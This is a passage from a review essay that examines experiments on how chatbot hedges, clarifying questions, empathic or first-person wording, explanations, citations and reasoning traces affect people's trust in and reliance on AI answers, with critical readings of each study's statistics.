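First-person doubt lowered agreement with the AI by about six points and raised accuracy by about nine. Impersonal doubt also lowered agreement and raised accuracy, but neither change was significant. In a direct comparison, the two kinds of doubt differed significantly only in people's desire to use the system, so these results don't establish that only first-person doubt works.

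The gain in accuracy is surprising, because the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong. Suppose people accept hedged answers *d* points less often than plain ones, whether or not the answers are right. If a share *w* of the wrong answers and a share *r* of the right answers have hedges, then the hedges widen the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers by

> d × (w − r)

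If hedging an answer lowers reliance on it by 30 points, hedging half of the wrong answers and none of the right ones widens the gap in reliance between right and wrong answers by 15 points. Random hedging affects the same share of right and wrong answers, so the gap shouldn't change.

Kim's participants could also check a hedged answer instead of just discounting it. Those in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of plain ones. Checking may help people find the mistake in a wrong answer, and they will usually still accept a right one. The next table shows how often people accepted each kind of answer.

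| Group | Right answers: plain / hedged | Wrong answers: plain / hedged |
|---|---|---|
| First-person doubt | 92.2% / 89.2% | 56.4% / 48.0% |
| Impersonal doubt | 94.8% / 83.1% | 67.2% / 52.0% |
| Plain answers only | 88.5% / none | 67.0% / none |

In both groups, hedges reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones. But people still accepted about half of the hedged wrong answers. Participants who never saw the AI gave the same wrong answers only 35.3% of the time, so the hedges removed only part of the overreliance. Kim and colleagues had not planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the first table.

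The gain in accuracy was also nearly as large on questions with plain answers as on those with hedged ones. People in the first-person group were right on 75.7% of the questions with hedged answers and 73.6% of those with plain ones, a difference that was not significant, while the group that saw no hedges was right on 63.9%. Seeing hedges on some questions may have made people more careful with all of them, although the first-person group may also have happened to include better searchers.

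### Doubt added to mistakes

A chatbot should help people more if it hedges mainly when it is wrong. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested this in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, using recordings of people and GPT-4.1 solving a puzzle together. The person could see the target pattern but not the board or the 24 pieces available to GPT-4.1. The person described each piece needed, and GPT-4.1 picked one and reported what it had done.

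The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people in the United Kingdom, who imagined that they were giving the instructions. For each move, participants chose whether to accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions:

| Version | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | How confident the AI sounded (0 to 100) |
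|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 85.5 |
| Original message, plus a description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 85.7 |
| Description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% | 58.5 |
| Description, plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 56.6 |
| Original message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% | 83.3 |

The original messages were often vague and sometimes just repeated the person's own words. Participants who saw them accepted wrong moves as often as right ones. Describing the chosen piece let participants compare the description with the instruction, which reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points without making the AI sound less confident.

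For the third version, the researchers used an answer key to hedge only the wrong moves. This reduced acceptance of wrong moves by another 21 points, which was only just significant (p = 0.049). Acceptance of right moves fell by 5 points, which was not significant. People who saw these hedges judged moves about as well as people who could see the board.

A real chatbot has no answer key, so the fourth version used the model's own uncertainty. In a separate request, GPT-4.1 gave each of the 24 pieces a probability, *p*, of being the right one. The researchers measured how spread out these probabilities were with a formula called entropy:

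> H = −Σ p ln(p)

Entropy is 0 when the model assigns all its probability to one piece and about 3.18 when it assigns equal probability to all 24. The researchers added a hedge when entropy was above 1.34, which is roughly the entropy of an even split between four pieces.

Sixty-nine percent of these hedges were on wrong moves, but random hedges would have done nearly as well because about 64% of all the moves were wrong. Compared with the description alone, the hedges reduced acceptance of the moves they marked from 57% to 41% when the move was wrong, and from 87% to 49% when it was right.

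Poelitz and colleagues conclude that hedges based on this weak signal "can do more harm than good". Their results support part of this. People who saw these hedges were significantly worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than people who saw the hedges based on the answer key. But harm has to be judged against the description alone, and in that comparison none of the differences in people's decisions was significant. The fall from 87% to 49% is large, but it comes from just 13 moves and the researchers did not test it separately.

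These hedges were nearly random, like Kim's, but they didn't clearly help. The most likely reason for the difference is that Kim's participants could look up the answer. Someone who can't see the board can judge a move only by its description. If the description seems to match the instruction, a hedge gives them a reason to doubt the move but no way to check it. Participants in this study could ask for an explanation, but they didn't get one because the exchange was a recording.

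In Kim's experiment, hedges reduced acceptance without improving accuracy when hedged and plain answers were compared within each group, but not when the first-person group was compared with the group that saw no hedges. Poelitz and colleagues summarise the first result as the experiment's overall finding.

### Learning how a chatbot uses its words

People who use a chatbot regularly can learn whether its confident answers are usually right. Zhou and colleagues studied this with a trivia game in which an AI character called Marvin answered questions about the capitals of little-known countries. Players could rely on Marvin's answer or choose to look it up later.

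In the first experiment, 25 people each saw 106 questions, each with only the beginning of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's", and never saw an answer. They relied on nearly 90% of the replies that began with a strengthener and on about the same share of plain statements. When the reply began with a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

These figures show how people interpret the wording, but its effect on real decisions is probably smaller. Kim's participants saw whole answers and still agreed with more than 70% of the hedged ones. Players in the trivia game had only the wording to judge by, and they could choose to look something up without doing the search. A person with a medical question has to spend time searching, and may find the rest of the answer convincing.

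The other experiments used complete answers. Three new groups of 25 people each played 50 rounds and learned after every round whether they had made the right choice. For the first group, Marvin used strengtheners only for right answers and hedges only for wrong ones. For the second, Marvin was overconfident, giving five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds. For the third, Marvin was underconfident, hedging five right answers in those rounds. In the last 30 rounds, Marvin's wording matched its accuracy perfectly for all three groups.

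| Marvin's wording in the first 20 rounds | Correct choices in the first 20 rounds | Correct choices in the last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers with strengtheners | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

The group whose Marvin was always well calibrated chose correctly 97% of the time over the whole game. Players recovered fully from early underconfidence, but not from early overconfidence. The 12-point gap in the last 30 rounds amounts to between three and four extra mistakes per player.

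Players in the overconfident group accepted 73% of the wrong answers that had strengtheners. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, and in the ordinary sense it was. But it was also a reasonable strategy for anyone who didn't know the capitals, because the game's gains and losses were equal and 66% of the answers with strengtheners in the first 20 rounds were right. Players who rejected confident answers after the early errors would have lost points, especially once those answers became reliable.

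The early errors also made players more likely to accept hedged answers. They accepted 9% of them, compared with 3% in the comparison setting, even though every hedged answer was wrong. They may have concluded that Marvin's wording meant little, whether confident or hedged. Tenney found that a confident mistake made people doubt a witness, but here such mistakes also led some people to ignore accurate warnings.

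These groups were small, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't taking the game seriously. That would also have removed people who tried but ignored or misread the wording, so ordinary users may learn less well than these results suggest. Participants also got feedback much sooner than chatbot users normally do. When people do see whether answers were right, that can influence them more than the wording. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin in which a model's observed accuracy affected acceptance more than the confidence it stated.

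### Who or what is uncertain?

A chatbot can express doubt about itself ("I'm not sure") or about the question ("it's not clear"). Zhang, Lee and Carter tested a related difference in *You Complete Me* (2022), with an AI assistant called ShapeBot. Participants guessed an object's category, saw ShapeBot's guess and then made a final decision. Guessing first makes the assistant's influence easier to see, since someone in Kim's experiment might have reached the AI's answer without its help.

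In the researchers' second study, ShapeBot explained its guess. Kim and colleagues report that some explanations used the first person ("I think") and others the third ("ShapeBot thinks"). The researchers also varied the strength of the verb, comparing "ShapeBot thinks" with "ShapeBot knows". Both changes affected how much people relied on the assistant. According to the project's summary, *Human-AI Teams and Complementary Expertise*, "embracing" language made people agree with ShapeBot more, and "distancing" language made them agree less.

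A user could in principle learn something about the evidence behind a guess from whether the chatbot says "thinks" or "knows", but not from whether it calls itself "I" or "ShapeBot", because both refer to the same program.

Kim and colleagues suggest that using the first person strengthens any message. That would explain why "I'm not sure" was a more effective warning than "it's not clear", and why Oba and Berger found "it seems to me" more persuasive than "it seems". It would also make first-person confidence risky, because "I'm certain" would be especially convincing even when the answer was wrong.

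But the results for individual answers don't fit this explanation well. In the impersonal group, people agreed with 84.7% of plain answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, a significant difference. In the first-person group, the figures were 79.5% and 73.4%, and the difference was not significant. So impersonal doubt seems to have had the larger effect on the answer it was attached to, while first-person doubt seems to have lowered agreement in general.

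One possible explanation is that "I'm not sure" may lead listeners to question the speaker's other answers too, while "It's not clear" gives them a reason to doubt only one. Participants' comments partly support this. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 20.7% of the first-person group mentioned the system's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question (51.5%, compared with 41.3%).

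It is reasonable to worry that a few hedges will make a chatbot's unhedged claims more convincing, but these figures don't prove it. Agreement with plain answers was slightly higher in the impersonal group (84.7%) than in the group that never saw a hedge (80.9%). In the puzzle study, people who saw hedges based on the model's uncertainty accepted 62% of the wrong moves without a hedge, compared with 56% of the same moves among people who saw only descriptions. With the answer-key hedges, acceptance was lower than with descriptions alone, at 37% compared with 51%. Nobody tested whether these differences were larger than chance would produce.

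### When trust stays the same

Some experiments find that expressing uncertainty has no effect on trust at all. Kellij and Kerstholt, in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, had 606 Dutch adults watch a video, just under two minutes long, of a first responder asking a chatbot about an emergency in a building. The researchers, who work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, varied two things. The chatbot used either human-like or machine-like language. Participants also received one of three levels of information about its reliability:

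- no information
- a statement that the chatbot was about 75% correct
- the same statement, plus colours in the chatbot's replies, with dark blue for information that was about 75% certain and light blue for about 25%

Average trust in the six groups ranged from 4.71 to 4.97 on a scale from 1 to 7. Neither the language nor the reliability information had a significant overall effect on participants' responses, which included how likely they were to send a team into the building. Trust was higher among people who thought the chatbot was intelligent and people who generally trusted AI.

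It is unclear whether reliability information had a statistically significant effect on trust. The paper gives a p-value of 0.072, above the usual limit of 0.05, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to a p-value of about 0.044, so one of the two numbers must be wrong. Either way, the effect was small. People who received no reliability information trusted the chatbot most, by about a quarter of a point.

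This experiment was also a weak test of hedges. It used percentages and colours to express uncertainty, never phrases such as "I'm not sure", and participants watched someone else use the chatbot. Many seem to have missed or forgotten the information, since only 62% of those who saw the colours later said they had been told anything about the chatbot's reliability. Participants also rated the human-like chatbot as only slightly more human than the machine-like one, at 3.09 compared with 2.86 on a scale from 1 to 5.

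The reliability information may have worsened people's memory of the video. Among those who watched the human-like chatbot, people with no such information scored 5.61 out of 7 on questions that mainly tested memory. Those who were told it was 75% correct scored 5.04, and those who also saw the colours scored 4.82. There was no such difference with the machine-like chatbot. Kellij and Kerstholt had not set out to study memory, so this needs a separate test.

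Their results largely agree with Kim's on the trust questionnaire that both studies adapted, although the two studies appear to conflict overall. Kim's participants rated the system 3.90 on average without hedges, 3.86 with first-person doubt and 4.00 with impersonal doubt, and these differences were not significant. First-person doubt changed how often people accepted answers and how much they wanted to use the system, but not how competent, honest or well-meaning they thought it was. If Kim and colleagues had measured only those beliefs, they would have reported no effect either.

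A company therefore can't tell from a trust survey alone whether its chatbot's hedges are working.

Asking people what they did only partly solves the problem, because their accounts can be wrong. Kim's participants said they had based their answer on their own reading of the linked sources in 64% to 72% of cases, depending on the group, but the researchers recorded them clicking on a link in only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the list of links as reading the sources. One participant said that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right.

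## Does a chatbot that seems to understand the user also seem more reliable?

Feeling understood is different from believing that an answer is correct, but the two are connected, because a chatbot that misunderstands a question will usually give a useless answer. Suppose a chatbot understands 80% of a user's questions, answers 70% of those correctly, and never gives a useful answer to the rest. The user can then expect a useful answer 56% of the time. Once the chatbot has shown that it understood a question, for example by correctly restating it, the figure rises to 70%. This justifies more trust in the answer, but no more than 70% confidence. A bare "I understand" is weaker evidence of understanding, so it justifies a smaller increase in trust.

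### A tutor that uses the word "understand"

Belosevic and Buschmeier showed 32 students exchanges in which another student gave a maths problem to a virtual tutor. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote three kinds of reply for the tutor. Every participant saw all three kinds and rated the statement "The virtual chatbot tutor can help the student" on a four-point scale.

| Tutor's reply | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A direct answer | 1.93 |
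| An acknowledgement such as "Alles klar" ("all right"), plus a clarifying question | 2.98 |
| An acknowledgement and a follow-up question, with verbs such as "understand" | 3.23 |

Most of the gain came without the word "understand". An acknowledgement and a question raised the rating by 1.05 points, and replies with "understand" scored only another 0.25 points higher. The reported test compares all three kinds of reply at once, so it doesn't show whether the 0.25-point difference is larger than chance would produce.

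The cause of the larger gain is also unclear, because the direct answers had neither an acknowledgement nor a question. Someone who thinks a good tutor finds out where a student is stuck would prefer the replies with questions, whatever their wording.

Another problem is that Belosevic and Buschmeier treat the helpfulness rating as an indirect measure of trustworthiness. People can find a tutor helpful without believing everything it tells them.

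Belosevic and Buschmeier also make an argument that doesn't depend on these figures. When a person says "I understand what you are trying to say", listeners take it as a sign that the speaker cares about their needs and goals, but a language model can produce the same sentence by accident. The researchers therefore want the phrase to prompt students to think about whether the reply is reliable. They propose a separate learning assistant that would offer to help when such a phrase appears, perhaps by putting it in quotation marks, and students could decline the offer.

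They have not tested whether this works. It might teach students to be suspicious of "I understand" and to pay less attention to mistakes in replies without that phrase.

### Clarifying questions before an answer

A chatbot gives better evidence of understanding by asking a question that visibly shapes its answer than by using the word "understand", but chatbots ask few clarifying questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Chengbo Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of clarifying questions with 180 people, who each made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half got an answer straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

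Each decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and an open preference. For example, people choosing a smart lock needed it installed within a week, but could fit it themselves or have someone else do it. Each person saw three answers, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For the smart lock, a faulty answer could suggest fitting the lock yourself, as the user preferred, but mention that a part would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch the error by comparing the answer with the list of requirements on their screen.

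All of the differences in this table were statistically significant.

| | No questions | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood their requirements and preferences (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

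Clarifying questions made people feel better understood and check less. General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups. Yet 81% of the people who answered questions agreed that being asked had made them trust the final answer more. They may have been thinking of that particular answer, while the trust questionnaire measured trust in the assistant in general.

The questions raised acceptance of correct answers (by 15 points) and faulty ones (by 13 points) about equally, so they didn't make people clearly worse at telling the two apart. This could help users overall if the chatbot is usually right, but two-thirds of the answers in this experiment were faulty.

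Some of the extra acceptance was also reasonable, because people who were asked questions then got a personalised answer. Without questions, the answer matched people's preferences only by chance, so they had more reason to ask for changes even when they had not noticed an error. Requests based on preference made up much of the difference, falling from 19% of all cases without questions to 11% with them. The share of faulty answers for which people described the actual error fell from 38% to 30%, which was not significant. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that clarifying questions increase acceptance of faulty answers than that they make people overlook errors.

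A comparison within the group that answered questions gives better evidence that people overlooked errors. The assistant asked them about two of the three parts of each decision. When its answer had an error in one of those two parts, people accepted the answer 60% of the time and described the error 23% of the time. When the error was in the third part, they accepted the answer 43% of the time and described the error 37% of the time.

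Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question about installation can make people feel that everything about installation is settled, including the deadline, which the question never mentioned. But the parts the assistant asked about were also the ones that followed the user's stated preference, and people may check a paragraph less carefully when it fits their wishes. They had also already thought about those topics, which could explain some of the faster reading. An experiment could separate these explanations by asking everyone the same questions and then ignoring half of the participants' replies.

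In 24% of the cases where people later said they had noticed an error, they had left the faulty paragraph unchanged. They said this after the researchers had explained the errors, so some may have wrongly believed in hindsight that they had noticed.

The results may not apply to factual mistakes. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement but only one found a statement that contradicted its source. The main experiment therefore used only broken requirements.

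Chatbots still have reason to ask questions. In four studies with a total of 163 people, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Better Health Conversations* that people with health questions valued a chatbot that asked for details first, even if they had to wait several turns for an answer. Patients may not know which details matter, so a question can improve the answer as well as make them feel understood.

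### Empathy and competence

Zheng's participants felt better understood without reporting more general trust, but another experiment found that trust increased. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, most of them young adults, chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 prompted to show minimal, medium or maximal amounts of particular traits. For 58 people, the traits were warmth and competence. For the other 57, they were cognitive empathy (working out what someone else thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling).

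The table shows how much ratings on a seven-point scale changed when the prompt went from the minimal to the maximal amount of a trait.

| Trait in the prompt | Chatbot's cognitive empathy | Chatbot's competence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | +1.0 | +3.0 | +2.3 |
| Warmth | +1.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Affective empathy | +0.5 | −0.2 (not significant) | no significant change |

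Prompting the chatbot to show cognitive empathy raised trust by half a point. All of that gain came between the minimal and medium levels, so users trusted a chatbot that expressed a lot of understanding no more than one that expressed a moderate amount.

However, the trust may have come from the chatbot's perceived competence rather than from users feeling understood. Prompts for affective empathy raised people's ratings of the chatbot's cognitive empathy slightly more than prompts for cognitive empathy did, yet they did not raise trust. Prompts for cognitive empathy, unlike those for affective empathy, also made the chatbot seem more competent. Across all four traits, trust rose most where perceived competence rose most. People probably trust a chatbot that works out what they want because its answers seem more useful. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and they measured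 trust only through ratings.

### Crediting a chatbot with intelligence or feelings

People's beliefs about a chatbot's mind may also affect whether they follow its advice. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 US adults 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, participants saw what they thought was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice named only a country, so its wording couldn't influence them.

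Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. The ratings fell into two groups, intelligence and experience. Ratings for intelligence, which covered abilities such as knowing, remembering and reasoning, averaged 59. Ratings for experience, which covered feelings such as happiness, fear and guilt, averaged 12.

People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were considerably more likely to switch to its answer, while those who credited it with a greater capacity for experience were slightly less likely to. The researchers suggest that people who saw it this way may have expected an emotional system to be biased or unpredictable. Separate ratings of ChatGPT's consciousness correlated with greater stated trust in its advice in general (0.25) but not with taking more of its advice (−0.10), so a trust survey alone would again have been misleading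 about reliance.

These results suggest that different mental-state verbs could have different effects. "I know" and "I remember" imply intelligence, while a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!" implies a feeling. "I understand" can imply either, depending on whether it is followed by "that you need a train before noon" or "how stressful this must be". But the experiment measured people's existing beliefs without trying to change them. Someone who had found ChatGPT useful before might both rate it as intelligent and take its advice, without one causing the other.

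Taking the advice did not help participants. The researchers had copied it from people who took an earlier version of the quiz. It was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for participants' own first answers. Participants switched answers in 58% of the cases where the advice disagreed with them, and 63.1% of their final answers were correct. Those who happened to get more accurate advice were no more willing to take it.

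Another experiment did try to change people's beliefs about whether language models have minds. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), 470 people either watched a short video presenting the models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. The companion video increased belief in the models' mental capacities. A follow-up with 604 people found no simple effect on how much participants relied on a model's factual answers. So persuading people that a chatbot has more of a mind does not necessarily make them rely more on its factual answers.

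### "Here's what I found"

A chatbot can also suggest that it has a mind by calling itself "I". In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested this with 2,165 adults in the United States. Each person asked a simulated chatbot 20 prepared questions, and it introduced its answers with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Half of the participants only read the answers, and the other half also heard them in a computer-generated voice. Everyone rated how accurate each answer was, how risky a mistake would be and whether they would check the answer elsewhere.

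Participants who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate and the system as more human-like. The voice made no clear difference to how risky they thought a mistake would be, whether they planned to check the answers, or how trustworthy they found the system overall.

Using "I" had no overall effect on any of these ratings, but its effect varied by topic. Participants rated answers about medicines as more accurate and less risky when the chatbot used "I", but rated answers about careers as less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the chatbot sound like an expert in the detailed answers about medicines and like someone giving an opinion in the answers about careers.

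The test of "I" was weak because the word appeared only in an opening line that every answer repeated, and participants may have stopped reading it. In Kim's experiment, first-person wording lowered agreement with the AI, but those sentences also expressed doubt about the answer, whereas "Here's what I found" gives no information about how certain the answer is.

Later writers have sometimes presented Cohn's result as more general than it is. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a survey of research on human-like language models, lists it among the evidence that first-person pronouns and emotional language increase credibility and lower perceived risk, but in the experiment "I" had these effects only for medicines.

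Human-like cues can also affect people's view of a chatbot's intentions without changing their view of its ability. *Tricking into trusting?* tested two such cues with 617 people. When ChatGPT appeared to be typing, people rated it as more benevolent, but the researchers report no such effect on ratings of its ability or integrity, the other two parts of trust they measured. They also report no such effect from addressing users personally.

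Researchers disagree about how people react when a human-like system makes a mistake. According to *Humanizing Machines*, human-like wording raises expectations, so a single failure can cause more anger and less satisfaction. Colombatto and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were slower to lose trust in human-like agents after seeing them make errors. Both could be true, since a customer can be angry about one mistake and still believe the next answer.

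### Feeling heard by a machine

People who share a problem often want to feel heard, meaning that someone understands and values them. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found in *AI can help people feel heard* that messages written by AI made recipients feel more heard than messages written by people. The AI was also better than people at detecting emotions. But recipients felt less heard when they learned that a message came from AI.

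The quality of the messages and the label therefore had opposite effects on how heard people felt. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* summarizes the results as showing that AI and human messages made people feel equally heard when both were labeled accurately. This comparison matters most for chatbots because their users normally know they are talking to a machine. It suggests that a well-written "I understand" can still make someone feel heard, though less than the same words from a person would.

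The label may have its effect partly because, as Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) note, people see AI as unable to truly feel or care. If so, a user may find a message perceptive but give the sender little credit for concern. People also don't necessarily seek out the source whose messages they rate most highly. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that people preferred to hear from a human when given the choice.

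None of those results show whether feeling heard makes people believe factual claims. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* comes closer because it measured both empathy and reliability. In the study, 1,050 people rated medical advice labeled as coming from a human, an AI or a human working with AI.

People rated the advice as slightly less empathic when the label named an AI, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Reliability ratings fell by almost exactly the same amount. The label that named both a human and an AI had similar effects. Ratings of how easy the advice was to understand did not change, so participants did not simply rate the AI's advice lower on everything.

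The advice seemed both less caring and less reliable, but the first impression may not have caused the second. People who doubt that an AI can care may also doubt its medical knowledge, for separate reasons. An experiment that kept the label the same and changed only the empathic wording would better test whether one belief leads to the other.

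## Do explanations, named sources and visible reasoning make wrong answers more convincing?

Chatbots often support an answer with reasons, links to web pages, or a display of the model's reasoning. This gives readers something to check. It also suggests that the chatbot had good grounds for its answer, which can reassure readers who don't check it.

Suppose the chatbot in the Porto example adds that the line is 300 kilometres long and that the fast train averages 150 kilometres an hour. Dividing the distance by the speed gives two hours, which contradicts the stated journey time of 2 hours and 50 minutes. But a reader who doesn't do the division may trust the answer more because it includes two exact figures. If the chatbot had invented figures that fitted its answer, the reader would have needed a timetable to find the mistake.

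In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers check factual claims. Those who read a model's explanations worked faster than those who used a search engine, and were about as accurate. But they relied too much on the explanations that were wrong.

### Explanations and links

Some of the researchers who had tested "I'm not sure, but" later tested explanations and links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer questions. One participant accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board until a source showed that ChatGPT had the wrong board size.

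They then ran an experiment with 308 adults in the United States, who each answered eight questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. One question was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer appeared either alone or with a paragraph of supporting facts, three links, or both. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the internet themselves.

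The last column of the table averages the results for right and wrong answers.

| Theta's reply | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw only the answer, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

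Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. When Theta gave no links, participants rated its justification 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones, so they evidently couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer (28%, compared with 65% for the answer alone).

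Links worked better, raising acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 10. They led to real, mostly accurate pages that would often contradict a wrong answer. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When people opened one, they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, compared with about 76% when they didn't. This difference may overstate the benefit of reading the sources, since people who open links may be more careful anyway.

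Whether a chatbot should add an explanation to its links depends on how often it is right. In this experiment, adding an explanation led participants to make 6.5 more correct decisions for every 100 right answers and 8.7 fewer for every 100 wrong ones. If those rates held for other chatbots, an explanation would help on average whenever the chatbot was right more than 57% of the time (8.7/(8.7 + 6.5)). Many chatbots do better than that on everyday questions. But the calculation assumes that losing a correct decision does only as much harm as gaining one does good.

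Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is just under half. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The contradictions arose by accident on three particular questions, so differences between the questions may account for some of that gap.

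### Links that do not support the answer

The links in that experiment were unusually good. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) also tested irrelevant ones. Their 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own, and ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences. The website added zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links from a web search for the answer, while others got links found for earlier participants' questions.

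People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Relevant citations raised trust by an estimated 0.39 points, and random citations, which had nothing to do with the answer, raised it by about 0.13. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

The evidence for a gain from random citations is weak, although the paper's abstract presents the gain as established. The only direct comparison with uncited answers covers only the random citations that people had checked, and it found no significant difference. The main analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the estimates look more certain than they are.

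The evidence that people rarely check citations is much stronger. Participants checked them for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, and checking meant only holding the mouse over a citation number to see the web address. Those who found a random citation this way did not trust later answers any less.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, in which 4,927 US adults rated answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions about public affairs. Links raised trust, and it made no difference whether they were all valid. However, the "invalid" version changed just one link, and in only seven of the nine answers; the other two already contained false references in both versions. The experiment therefore shows that people overlook one bad link among several, but not that a wholly false list of sources would be as convincing as a real one.

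Li and Aral also found that people clicked more and spent longer on an answer when it had links. So links can encourage checking and raise trust at the same time. But chatbots use attribution phrases far more often than they supply web addresses, so many replies have no links to follow.

A hedge may encourage people to check an answer's source. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study at a 2025 workshop, Sohn, Hong and Park had six people decide whether to accept answers to quiz questions. Some answers began with "I'm not sure", and every answer had a button that opened its source. Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers with the hedge and 30% of those without it. After opening the source, they accepted 58% of the answers whose source matched and 16% of those whose source was unrelated.

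This agrees with the earlier finding that people did more of their own searching after a first-person hedge. But six people are too few to establish the size of the effect, and some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Participants couldn't have told matching sources from unrelated ones without opening them, yet the figures together imply that when they left a source unopened, they accepted nearly every answer if the source was unrelated but only about 62% if it matched.

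### Reasoning traces and false trust

Many newer models write a long passage of intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether seeing this text helps people who can't solve the problem themselves. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a highly competitive Indian entrance exam, expecting the participants to know enough to follow an explanation but not enough to work out the answer.

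Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus of 25 cents for each correct judgement. The participants were in five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against it.

The study defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

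> false trust = wrong answers judged correct ÷ all answers judged correct

If someone accepts five answers and two of them are wrong, their false trust is 40%. Someone who accepts answers at random would average 50% here, because half the answers were wrong.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
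| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

These results don't fit the paper's main conclusion very well. Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase acceptance of answers whether or not they are correct, and that traces and summaries can hinder the detection of errors. But people who saw traces accepted wrong answers at almost the same rate as people who saw no explanation, and those who saw summaries accepted slightly fewer. False trust was highest in the group with no explanation. The researchers suggest that those participants knew too little to judge an answer without one.

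Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about 4 points. That increase could be due to chance, because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and groups of that size would often differ by 7 points by chance. The arguments for and against had the best result on wrong answers, but that could also be due to chance. The main text reports no significance tests for these comparisons.

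Reasoning traces did not help people spot wrong answers in this study. People rejected 46% of the wrong answers with or without a trace. A long derivation of a wrong answer contains an error, but a reader who can't solve the problem may have little chance of finding it.

False trust also depends on how accurate the chatbot is, so the percentages in the table don't carry over to other settings. If R1 had been right 90% of the time and people had still accepted right and wrong answers at the rates they did, false trust with a reasoning trace would have been about 7%. Someone comparing two chatbots by this measure could mistake a more accurate model for one with better explanations.

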